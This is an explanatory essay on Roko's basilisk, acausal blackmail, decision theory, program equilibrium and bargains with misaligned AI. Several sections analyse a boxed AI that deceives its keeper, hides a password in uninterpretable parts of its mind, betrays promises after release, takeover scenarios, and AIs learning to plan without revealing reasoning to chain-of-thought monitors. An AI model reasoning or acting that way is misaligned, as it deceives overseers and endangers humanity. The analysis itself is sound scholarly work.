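As an argument for helping, the basilisk needs six premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Somebody will build an AI that can find out who helped to bring it about and can punish the others.
2. This AI will want people in its past to have helped.
3. It will punish those who knew about it and held back, even though that cannot change what they did.
4. People living now can predict the AI well enough for their choices to depend on whether it would really punish them.
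5. The prediction will make people help the AI more than it makes them oppose it.
6. No other possible agent makes a threat or promise that outweighs this one.
7. Anyone who understands the argument therefore has a reason to help.

Someone could accept that a very powerful AI is coming and still doubt that it could punish the right people. Many of its targets may be dead by then, so it would have to make copies of them to punish. For the threat to work, the original people would have to care what happened to the copies.

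The AI's wish for help is harder to explain if the AI is benevolent, as Roko supposed. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI acting on humanity's considered values would never torture people for failing to donate, since torture and blackmail are contrary to those values. Later versions replace benevolence with a preference for existing, which is plausible for an AI with almost any goal. But most individuals have little effect on when an AI is built or which one is built, so the AI would gain little by influencing any one of them.

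Most of the commenters who rejected Roko's post in 2010 denied that the AI would carry out its threat. Punishment would require an unusual decision theory or a taste for revenge, and developers have no evident reason to want either. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the most obvious obstacle but did not think it conclusive, because most arguments against mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are also arguments against the reasoning behind this objection.

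There is also little sign that the threat makes people help. One participant in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that human psychology cannot process acausal blackmail and that nobody has changed their investment in AI because of it. In April 2026 a LessWrong user who disputes the consensus cited the number of people disturbed by the basilisk as evidence that it could work. But people can lose sleep over the basilisk and avoid the subject without contributing anything to an AI.

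The conclusion depends on every premise. Suppose someone is certain that the AI will exist and will want help, and gives each of the next three premises a one-in-ten chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all of them are true is then one in a thousand. If the stakes were ordinary, that would be low enough to ignore the threat, but someone who fears the basilisk can always imagine a punishment bad enough to make up for the low probability.

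### Why an empty threat would serve the AI better

In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a fuller reply, which focuses on what people can know about the AI. A blackmailing AI would do best if people believed the threat and helped, and it then punished no one, because it would get their help without using resources on punishment. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the other expects cooperation and cooperates. To rule this out, the other player needs very strong knowledge of how the first will decide.

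For the basilisk's threat to work, a person would have to be able to distinguish an AI that will punish her from one that only seems likely to. If she cannot, she will behave the same way in both cases, and the AI has no reason to punish her. Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying. He added that two AIs that both wanted to cooperate might go to great lengths to understand each other, since both would benefit. A potential victim has no such motive, because learning to verify the threat would give the AI a reason to carry it out.

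People have raised two objections to this reply. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post by LessWrong moderator Raemon, asked why the AI couldn't reason that torture slightly increases the probability that people cooperate. But any increase would come from the fear of torture, and if people would be equally afraid of an AI that never tortured anyone, actual torture adds nothing.

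The user who disputed the consensus in 2026 argued that a person needs to understand only the small part of the AI's reasoning that bears on punishment, and that this part is simple enough for a human to follow. That may be true of the case for punishing, but a person could understand that case without knowing whether the AI would act on it or consider it and set it aside. The user concedes that if the AI could logically set the reasoning aside, then a human who had thought it sound was mistaken.

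Yudkowsky said he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case the one he had described turned out to be flawed. Readers cannot weigh arguments they have not seen, so these should add little to anyone's confidence. The published objection is enough to show that the threat does not work against people as they are now. Whether any human could meet the sensitivity condition is a larger question that depends on how prediction works.

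### Do opposite threats cancel out?

Even someone who thinks there is a small chance that the threat is real has to consider the opposite threat too. Let a be the chance of an AI that punishes people who did not help it, b the chance of an AI that punishes people who did help, and L the loss from being punished. The expected loss from punishment is a × L for someone who holds back and b × L for someone who helps, so the two threats together add (a − b) × L to the case for helping. If helping means giving up something worth C, the threats give enough reason to help only when (a − b) × L is greater than C.

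For example, let L be a billion units and C be 100. If a is three in ten million and b is one in ten million, the threat adds 200 units to the case for helping, which is more than C, so she should help. If the two chances are swapped, the threat subtracts 200 units, and she should hold back even if C were zero. No one can estimate either chance well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

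Many different AIs could be the one that punishes people. Two possible AIs with opposed goals might each punish people who worked for the other, so helping either would be dangerous. A participant in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compared the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. One can easily imagine any number of gods with incompatible demands, and there is no particular way to know which to bet on. Versions of the basilisk already differ in what they require. Roko's AI would punish people who failed to fund work against extinction, while the user who revived the argument in 2026 thought that a person convinced by it would try to speed up AI. Someone who campaigned to slow AI down for safety might meet the first demand while violating the second.

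The cancellation argument has a gap, because nobody has shown that a equals b. Not knowing two probabilities is different from knowing that they are the same, and if L is large enough, even a tiny difference matters. The 2026 user argued that an AI is more likely to want to exist than to want not to, and that far more people have heard of the basilisk than of its opposite. The user added that we can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but we can still expect it to value a queen above a pawn.

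Another LessWrong user answered that people understand chess and have watched many games, but have no comparable knowledge of how superintelligent AIs would bargain. The fame of an idea among humans also has little influence on which AI they build. And because making one AI more likely makes others less likely, an AI's wish to exist produces opponents as well as supporters. These replies weaken the claim that a is larger than b, but they don't show that the two are equal. One participant supposed that there were 10^100 kinds of agent on each side and concluded that the question was not worth a moment's thought. That conclusion follows only if every kind is about equally likely, which is the point in dispute.

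A better answer is that a and b depend on how people respond. An AI that punishes for strategic reasons does so to get help, so a is lower if the threat of punishment would not make people help. If people gave in easily, a would rise, but so would b, since rival AIs would then have a reason to make counter-threats. One LessWrong user compared yielding to paying the Danegeld, the tribute that English kings gave Viking raiders, who came back for more. A reader who estimates a from how frightened she feels is assuming that she would give in. If she would refuse, the part of a that comes from strategic punishment is smaller for her.

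That still leaves AIs that punish people for no strategic reason. An AI might hate those who held back, or those who helped, or everybody. Such an AI gives no one an acausal incentive, and we have no evidence about which group it would prefer to hurt.

The main post in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to avoid these problems by supposing that the reader may already be in a simulation. The writer guesses that in the ordinary world one person in ten thousand asks whether to help create simulated people who wonder about the same question and suffer if they refuse. In a universe full of such simulations, nearly everyone would ask it. Asking it is therefore supposed to favour the simulation hypothesis by a factor of 10,000. But the result depends on the starting probability. If that is one in a billion, the factor raises it only to about one in a hundred thousand. The factor also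 applies to any hypothesis that fills the universe with people thinking about the question, including one in which the simulators punish everybody who agrees to help. It multiplies a and b alike, so it doesn't show which is larger. The writer later doubted the calculation because exactly one observer is him on either hypothesis, so he may have no more reason than before to think that he is simulated.

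### Refusing to give in to threats

In a 2010 comment, Yudkowsky recommended taking part in all beneficial acausal trades and ignoring all acausal blackmail. The idea is that a person who always refuses is not worth threatening. Suppose a threatener gains G if his target yields and loses K if she refuses and he carries out the threat. If he always carries it out when she refuses, and he expects her to yield with probability y, making the threat is worth y × G − (1 − y) × K to him. When y is zero, he loses K, however large G is.

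Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Fiona, an FDT agent who receives a blackmail letter demanding $1,000. She compares a world in which her decision procedure pays and she loses the money with one in which it refuses and the blackmailer, having predicted this, never writes. She therefore refuses, and so avoids being blackmailed in the first place. If FDT agents paid once they had the letter, they would attract more blackmail and usually end up worse off. Fiona's reasoning requires her to consider a world without a letter while she is holding one, and critics such as Schwarz reject this.

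A CDT agent may pass up a chance to bind itself to refuse blackmail. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the agent gets this chance after the researcher with the computer virus has obtained the agent's original program but before he decides whether to release the virus.

A CDT agent turns down the chance to become a refuser. It thinks that changing itself now cannot affect what the researcher learns from the old program, so he will probably release the virus anyway. Once he does, it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. Depending on how it models the situation, it might even pay $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser. An agent that sees the researcher's copy as running its own decision procedure accepts the change, expects the copy to do the same, and never faces the demand. So a policy of refusal is most effective when the threatener can foresee it.

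One person's refusal does not affect how other people behave, but refusal can make threats not worthwhile even if some people give in. In the earlier example, where an AI gains 100 units from each helper and uses 1 on each punishment, the AI benefits from punishing refusers only if the threat persuades more than about 9 additional people per thousand to help.

LessWrong has also seen an ordinary threat. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a user called waitingforgodel, who was angry about the deletions, said that he was using an automated program to watch for deleted comments. If it found any, he would send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, in favour of a law that he believed would make a friendly AI less likely. The ban still continued for years, which is consistent with a policy of refusing to give in to threats, although Yudkowsky might have kept it for other reasons.

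### Threats, offers and misleading demands

Anyone who wants to refuse threats but accept offers needs a way to tell them apart. A natural test is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the other party had never taken an interest in influencing her. By that comparison, a threat makes her worse off if she refuses, while an offer makes her better off if she accepts and changes nothing if she refuses. An AI that punished people who failed to help would be making a threat. A reader commenting on the LessWrong article asked about an AI that helps those who tried to create it and does nothing to anybody else. That AI would be making an offer, and there is no reason to refuse an offer merely to discourage similar offers.

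The participant who doubted that acausal blackmail affects human behaviour had met two people who, independently of each other and of Roko's idea, hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. Here too, it is uncertain whether the AI would follow through. Someone who hopes for such a reward also faces a version of the cancellation problem, because she does not know which AI will be in a position to reward anyone.

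The baseline for the test can be unclear. Parfit's driver tells the stranded traveller that he will rescue her for $1,000. This is an offer if drivers usually ignore stranded strangers, but it looks like a threat to leave her behind if they usually rescue people for free. An AI that would have shared its wealth with everybody, but decides to share it only with its helpers, raises the same problem. Classifying its policy requires knowing what it would have done if nobody could respond.

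In evidential blackmail, the case of the letter about a possible scandal, a rule against yielding to threats in this sense would not protect an agent disposed to pay, because the researcher does not threaten to cause a scandal. He only chooses when to write, and she hears from him 99.6% of the time, against 0.4% for an agent disposed to refuse. She also needs to notice that paying would not prevent a scandal.

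Some people who worry about the basilisk may be making the same mistake as the EDT agent who pays. If someone helps an AI project to reassure herself that she is not the kind of person who gets punished, she is helping in order to get good news about herself.

### Commitment races

A threatener can adopt a firm policy too, by committing to punish anyone who refuses, even people who would never yield. A target who learns of this before deciding may do better by giving in. But if she commits to refusing before the threatener decides, it does better by leaving her alone. In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this situation a commitment race. Each side gains by committing first, so each is pressed to commit before thinking carefully. If both commit, the threatener carries out a punishment that benefits neither. Agents who never communicate can still have this problem, because each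 may try to settle its policy before working out the other's.

Yudkowsky argues that sensible agents would not reward whoever commits first. He uses the ultimatum game, in which two people split $10 if they agree on the shares and get nothing if they don't. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more. Committing to the demand early doesn't help, because his response doesn't depend on when the other player committed.

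Under this method, Yudkowsky averages about $3.33 when the other player demands $6, compared with $5 from a fair division, because one time in six neither player gets anything. When the demand is $8, he agrees slightly less than 5/8 of the time and averages about $1.25. He accepts these losses to avoid encouraging unfair demands. Applied to the basilisk, the same rule implies that if a threatener's fair share for not torturing someone is zero, the probability of yielding should also be zero.

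He also argues that rational agents should oppose anyone who threatens to do the reverse of what others value, but not respond in kind. One proposal in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* would respond in kind by having people commit to creating thousands of AIs that punish any AI which tortures simulated people. Another participant objected that this would mean creating intelligent beings in order to punish them, which is much of what is wrong with the basilisk. The proposal would also add another party to the race.

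The ultimatum example works well because $5 is an obvious fair share. Two agents with different ideas of fairness could both use Yudkowsky's method in good faith and still sometimes end up with nothing. Yudkowsky said he expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover every case, but he offered no proof. The LessWrong article acknowledges that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Nor has anyone shown that a logical decision theory would give in to blackmail, or in which situations it might. The gap in FDT is a more basic obstacle. FDT lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm produced a different output, and without one it is hard to prove that refusing would have prevented the threat.

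This gap matters less for humans than it may for AIs. A person has other reasons to ignore the basilisk, especially that she cannot tell an empty threat from a real one. Two advanced AIs might know each other well enough to tell the difference, and so lose that protection. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between AIs and humans probably doesn't work, but was quite worried about what would happen once people had developed advanced AI, whether or not it shared human values.

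The user who disputed the consensus in 2026 argued that LessWrong's members agree that the threat fails but give different reasons, none of them decisive. The user doubted that someone who had already thought deeply about the basilisk could still commit herself to refusing, and suggested that she might be safer complying. But disagreement among critics does little to help the basilisk argument, which fails if any one of its premises is false, so critics who each reject a different premise can all be right. Complying would also expose her to any AI that punishes helpers, and would make threats like the basilisk more worthwhile. An earlier respondent had told the same user that whether acausal extortion works is partly a matter of choice, because people create the incentive by acting on such thoughts and can decline to do so.

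### People the idea has frightened

Fear of the basilisk has hurt some people even though the basilisk does not exist. RationalWiki's article quotes Roko as wishing he had "never learned about any of these ideas". In 2023 Raemon wrote that about once a month the moderators encountered a new user worried about acausal extortion. The user would post about it, others would explain why there was no need to worry, and the user would then ask about some special case the explanation had not covered. In Raemon's experience, no amount of explanation was really satisfying.

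Raemon suspected that many of these people were in an anxiety loop that further thinking kept going. Some might have been anxious for unrelated reasons and attached their anxiety to the basilisk. He acknowledged that this is hard to judge from the inside. One reader replied that he had been thinking about such threats for about ten months and could not find a satisfactory way to let go. He had tried to confront his fears by reading several pages about them, including Raemon's, but still felt stuck. He found an essay on cooperation among distant civilisations, which Raemon had recommended as reassurance, more frightening than before.

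Raemon's advice is mostly practical. He suggests getting enough sleep, eating well, seeing friends and exercising, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is difficult. He also recommends talking to a therapist, and seeing a psychiatrist about possible depression or anxiety if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. He guesses that one of these conditions is relevant in more than 30% of cases where the worry has lasted over a month. A commenter adds that a therapist does not need to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

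He proposes that people whose friends have dismissed the subject ask one of those friends for one or two serious conversations, in person or by video, with a break in between. The aim should be to understand the matter well enough to move on. Another commenter objected that aiming to move on means not taking the question seriously, and that advice about feelings is no substitute for an argument. Raemon compared the urge to keep investigating to wanting to text a former partner at two in the morning. Acting on it might be a good idea, he argued, but usually only after the urge has weakened.

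He presented all this as first guesses. He did not know what worked and had not seen anyone go from very worried to unworried. But he knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously without fearing extortion, and who spent most of their time on their jobs, their friends and ordinary pleasures such as hiking and music.

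## Can a human's choice today depend on what an AI will later do?

The basilisk fails as a threat partly because its targets cannot distinguish an AI that would punish them from one that only seems likely to. People who hope to make a deal with a future AI likewise cannot tell whether it would keep its promises. If they would treat a trustworthy AI and a treacherous one the same way, their choice does not meet the sensitivity condition, and the AI gains nothing by being trustworthy.

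In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only needs to treat one-boxers and two-boxers slightly differently. A predictor who fills the opaque box for 51% of one-boxers and 50% of two-boxers meets this condition. One who fills it for 90% of people, regardless of what they will choose, does not, so the agent should take both boxes.

Nate Soares applied this reasoning to AI in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He was responding to the suggestion that a hostile AI might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because it followed a logical decision theory. Soares thought this confused following such a theory with being friendly. Agents that follow one cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only when doing so furthers their own goals. An AI with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example of an unintended goal, would cooperate with humans only if it expected more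 paperclips from doing so than from taking everything.

### A promise from a boxed AI

Soares imagines a person who keeps such an AI in a box, meaning a computer it cannot leave without her help. The AI gets nothing unless she releases it, but once out it can take the whole reachable universe. She offers to release it in return for half, which seems to benefit them both.

She studies the AI's code. She doesn't fully understand it, and she understands even less about the more powerful mind it will create, but it looks to her like the kind of agent that keeps bargains. She puts the chance that it will keep this one at 50%, which makes letting it out worth a quarter of the universe on average. She lets it out because that is more than she expects from the AI that a competitor will release if she waits.

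Long afterwards, the AI considers whether to hand over her half. It concludes that she would have released it even if it had been going to betray her, because a treacherous AI that looked the same would also have got a 50% estimate. Sharing therefore did nothing to get it out of the box, and betrayal gives it twice as many paperclips. Her estimate may have been reasonable given the evidence, but it did not depend on what this AI would do.

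Let h be the chance that she releases the AI if it would share, and t the chance that she releases it if it would betray her. If it promises her a share s of the universe, it can expect h × (1 − s) by keeping its word and t by breaking it, so keeping the promise is better for the AI only when t is less than h × (1 − s). In Soares's story h and t are both 1, so sharing half yields 0.5 and betrayal yields 1. If she instead examined the AI well enough to release it 90% of the time when it was honest and 30% when it was treacherous, sharing half would yield 0.45 and betrayal 0.3. For the AI to do better by sharing half, she has to be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. Even then, the AI must be the kind that keeps its promise after release, since a CDT agent would keep everything once it was out.

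The AI has a strong incentive to let a human see that it would keep its word, but Soares argues that it has an even stronger incentive to fool her. It could hide a password in a part of its mind that she cannot interpret, and keep bargains only with those who understand its mind well enough to find the password. It would then deal honestly with an alien superintelligence, which would find the password, but betray the human, who would not.

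Soares compares someone in her position to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent who plays the prisoner's dilemma against the rock defects, because the rock cooperates anyway. He allows an exception if other agents punish players who exploit rocks. Suppose one opponent in ten is a rock, and the others cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with rocks. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with everybody averages 3. A player who defects against rocks gets 5 from each rock but only 1 from everyone else, averaging 1.4. Cooperating with rocks remains the better policy until they make up half of the opponents. Soares doubts that the universe contains many powerful agents who punish others for exploiting the gullible.

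He expects the real situation to be worse than the story. A superintelligent AI would probably manipulate the person or break out, and the decision would be made by an institution that eventually released the AI because its competitors were close behind. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay argued similarly that humanity as a whole seems likely to build a powerful AI whether or not it would cooperate, so the AI would have no reason to reward people for building it.

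### Would a smaller promise be easier to secure?

If she asks for only a millionth of the universe, the formula requires t to be lower than h by just over one part in a million. A commenter on Soares's essay accepted his argument about large shares but not about tiny ones. The commenter thought it somewhat likely that a misaligned AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want, but that it might still kill many people while taking power.

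Soares considers an even smaller request, for a single star system, which he puts at about 10^-24 of the reachable universe. He thinks a superintelligence could become confident enough to refuse even that. It would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, which it could get by scanning the person's brain or establishing that she had never looked at the relevant part of its code. He adds that people may be better than chance at telling aligned AIs from misaligned ones, but the relevant question for this AI is whether the decision to release it depended on its own later conduct.

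This reply is convincing if the AI can reconstruct how she decided. Even an updateless AI could then adopt a policy of paying only those who had really checked. The reply is weaker if the records are gone, or if her check was good enough to leave some doubt. Nobody can measure how confident a superintelligence would be about this, so we can't rule out small payments on these grounds alone. Soares concedes that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star.

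A late commenter considered a case with assumptions that favour the human: a perfect box, a person nobody can manipulate, and an AI able to make its mind fully readable. Small bargains then seemed possible, but their size depended on the AI's alternatives. If another laboratory would soon release a different AI, the two AIs might do better by dividing the universe between them than by giving humans a share. The person could then bargain only over the extra territory the first AI would reach by starting sooner. The commenter guessed that this might still amount to a few galaxies.

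### Is checking one promise as hard as aligning an AI?

Soares argues that anyone who can verify such a bargain doesn't need it. People who can deal with devils, he writes, "can simply summon angels instead". To verify the bargain, he says, a person has to confirm that the AI's idea of what it owes matches what she wants, or she may end up with human-shaped piles of paperclips. That requires specifying what people value in terms the AI uses, which is a large part of the alignment problem. She also has to confirm that no hidden part of the AI's mind will later overrule the promise.

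His most direct argument is that she could use the same skill differently. She could store the AI on a disk and refuse to run it again unless it wrote the code for a new AI that would spend 99.9% of the universe on human values and 0.1% on paperclips. If she can verify what an AI will do with its half of the universe, she should be able to verify what the new AI will do with all of it. The new AI wouldn't be keeping a bargain, so she wouldn't have to rely on its decision theory.

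This argument works well for the promise Soares has in mind, to spend half the universe on what humans value, because that promise has almost the same content as an aligned AI's goal. It is less clear whether the argument works for narrower promises, such as one only to leave the solar system alone. That promise is easier to state than human values, and being able to verify it would not tell someone how to build an AI that runs hospitals well. Similarly, software engineers can sometimes prove that a program never alters a certain file without showing that it does anything useful.

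But a narrow promise is easier only because there is less to specify. The AI would still have to keep it after becoming far more capable, rewriting itself and building successors, and it would have strong reason to look for loopholes. To be sure that the AI would keep the promise, she would need much of the understanding that an alignment researcher needs. The two tasks therefore share a difficult part, but Soares has not shown that they are equally hard in every case. One participant in the discussion suspected that predicting whether a future AI would reward its makers might be harder than aligning it directly.

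If an AI remains under human control, an external mechanism could let people rely on it without understanding its mind. In the same way, a person can rely on a contract with a stranger, without knowing what the stranger is like, because a court will enforce it. This would not work for the AI in Soares's story, which could dismantle any mechanism once released.

Another option is to let the AI act first. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a proposal written to provoke disagreement, suggests that humans commit to rewarding misaligned AIs that cooperate when they could have helped other AIs take over. Humans would give the reward only after AI had transformed the world, when checking what an AI had done should take very little effort. Humans would not have to verify an AI's promise about the future, but the AI would have to trust theirs, so the difficulty of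 binding later generations of humans returns. This arrangement also gives no protection against an AI that expects to gain more from taking over than from the reward.

### How two programs can verify each other

Computer scientists have described a setting in which agents do meet the sensitivity condition. Two players each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. He showed that programs in such an equilibrium can cooperate, even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the ordinary game.

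The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No one can exploit it, but adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy makes two CliqueBots defect against each other.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if there is none. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

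Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although this is harder to see. Each one's choice depends on finding a proof about the other, so it might seem that neither would find one and both would defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved. For any sentence P in the language of arithmetic, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they prove P itself. The axioms can therefore prove that conditional only for sentences they already prove, although one might expect them to prove it for every sentence.

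Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The proof then runs as follows:

1. Anyone can see from the second program's code that if A is provable, it will find the proof and cooperate. So the axioms prove "if A is provable, then B". In the same way, they prove "if B is provable, then A".
2. If the joint sentence "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
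3. Putting these together, the axioms prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The two programs need not share code. Barasz and colleagues point out that they can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. They cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and defects only if it finds none. If two copies of a program instead cooperated unless they could prove that the other would defect, the same theorem would lead both to defect.

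FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, the software equivalent of Soares's rock, even though defecting would earn it a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. An AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would honour a bargain with someone who would have kept a treacherous AI in its box, but betray someone who would have released any AI.

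A person who behaved like FairBot would release the AI only after proving that it would share. A treacherous AI would then stay in its box, because no such proof would exist, but an AI that would share could get out by being provably honest.

### What Critch's bounded version adds

The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no physical computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limited the search to proofs of up to k characters. His FairBot defects if it finds no proof within that limit that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to this version, because a proof about short proofs may itself exceed the limit.

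Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that takes proof length into account. If the axioms prove, for every k, that a statement about k is true whenever it has a sufficiently short proof, then they prove the statement for every k above some threshold. The maximum length that counts as sufficiently short must grow with k, but if proofs are encoded efficiently, it only has to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of k. It follows that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate when k is large enough. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the two copies would cooperate, and that all of them at first got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for it.

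He extended the result to pairs of different programs, provided each cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. Each program must also allow longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. He imagines the two programs running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer causes the other, so a causal decision theorist might advise one program to print "defect" while its opponent cooperates. But no program can do this against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it can't find one for a program that defects.

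Critch's theorem shows that some threshold exists but not how large it is. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate in a weak proof system. Until someone has usable numbers, we don't know how much computation even a simple pair of agents would need to cooperate.

### From short programs to trained AI systems

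In a later essay, *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argued that distant civilisations could reach agreements by writing proofs or arguments about each other, which he considers much more efficient than simulating each other. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed in a review that abstract reasoning is a more realistic route than literal simulation, but she was very much unconvinced that Löb's theorem is the right mathematical model. She objected that searching for proofs is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend these results naturally far beyond FairBots playing the prisoner's dilemma. She expects cooperation between rational agents to have some mathematical justification, but a different one.

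Finding a proof by search is very hard even when the proof is short. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and a proof about an advanced AI would be far longer. Clever search can skip most of the possibilities, and if a proof exists, the AI could supply it, leaving the human only to check it. But somebody would first have to express "will share half the universe" as a precise statement about a program, and the program's distant future behaviour would have to follow from its code in a manageable number of steps.

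Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a FairBot that does not use proof search. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies what it does. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5%, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. Oesterheld shows that this program also reaches a cooperative equilibrium with a FairBot that relies on proofs. But it has to run its opponent, and nobody can run a superintelligence that does not yet exist to see how it behaves once it is free.

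*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof-based theory into a form that a computer can check, then relaxes the assumption that each program can read all of the other's code. Instead, programs receive only a probability distribution over the opponents they might be facing. If that distribution is the same for every opponent, the program learns nothing and the players are back in the ordinary game. In the experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. This partial transparency is closer to the position of a person with partial knowledge of an AI, and the result suggests that sensitivity can come in degrees. But the experiments still used the prisoner's dilemma, so they only partly answer Kosoy's second objection.

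Language models have made the programs more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. An approximate reading can be enough, since the boxed AI's incentive depends on how much more often the person releases honest AIs than treacherous ones. But when a language model writes a short cooperative program, only that program becomes readable. The program does not constrain the model's own later behaviour, which depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training.

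Verifying a trained AI's promise would therefore require reading its weights, which is the aim of interpretability research. Levine wrote in September 2026 that current training methods produce illegible AI. Even the engineers who design a system can often follow its thinking only by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. Investigators relied on such transcripts to help reconstruct what AI agents had been thinking when they hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026. Such a reconstruction is easier than establishing what an agent will do years later, when it is more powerful and no longer needs anyone's approval. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Methods for steering a model by adjusting its internal activity are also often brittle and unreliable.

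A treacherous AI might carelessly reveal its plans in its chain of thought, which would make people somewhat less likely to release it than an honest AI. But an AI that knew its reasoning was monitored could learn to plan without revealing anything there. People would then be as likely to release it as an honest one, and these are the AIs that matter most. Better interpretability tools could make such plans detectable again. For now, a human's choice can depend on an AI's present behaviour and some of its visible reasoning, but hardly at all on whether it would keep a promise after gaining power.

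### Correlation without verification

An EDT agent can cooperate with a near copy whose code she has never seen, so evidential reasoning does not require anyone to verify a promise. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for a similar idea, that two rational players in the same situation should reach the same answer, as two good students do when given the same arithmetic problem. Barasz and colleagues started from this idea but replaced the assumption that the players are similar with an ability to predict what the other player will do.

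A person deciding whether to release a boxed AI can expect little help from any correlation between her choice and the AI's. She is guessing under pressure from competitors, while the AI decides much later, with far greater knowledge and different goals. By then it knows that she released it, so it has no evidential reason to share. Correlation is more likely to help agents who reason alike and have to choose without knowing what the other has done.

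## Could payment from worlds where alignment succeeds persuade a hostile AI to spare humanity?

Someone deciding whether to release a boxed AI can't check what it will do years later. A future civilisation that has built an aligned AI, one that shares human aims, would be much better informed and might do the bargaining instead. With that AI's help, the civilisation could simulate hostile AIs that had just seized power and reward those that left humanity alone, in the hope that a real one would do the same.

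Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this plan in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He supposed that in 2040 people would either build a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue one. The rogue AI's only goal would be to complete a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it would be about to turn the Earth into computing machinery to do so. Nelson wanted to make it doubt whether its surroundings were real, and he gave this a low but non-zero chance of working. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text addressed to such machines, calls the idea "Rolf Nelson's attack" and describes a version in which a friendly AI tests all possible young rogue AIs.

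The plan resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2004. Dr Evil learns that he may be a duplicate, and that the duplicate will be tortured unless the duplicate gives up his plans. Elga concluded that this should deter Dr Evil, though he was not entirely comfortable with the conclusion. One critic of Nelson's plan replied that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world, and that the simulators would see this and have no reason to threaten it. Others recast the plan as cooperation, in which rogue and friendly AIs simulate each other and both gain. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly mentions the idea as "anthropic capture", meaning the influence that possible simulators would have over an AI unsure whether it is in a simulation.

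### An offer of ten planets

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi relies on a reward instead of a threat. His plan has five steps:

1. Humans build an aligned superintelligence, and their civilisation settles a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool only a young AI, which is just clever enough to take over a world and has not yet built far more powerful successors.
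3. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. It has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, avoid harming the humans, and rewrite its own code so that it never will. The humans must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI has to rewrite itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
5. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

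Matolcsi thinks computer simulations would be convincing enough. If they weren't, the civilisation could use real planets under a false sky, where life would evolve and build AI while tiny robots watched.

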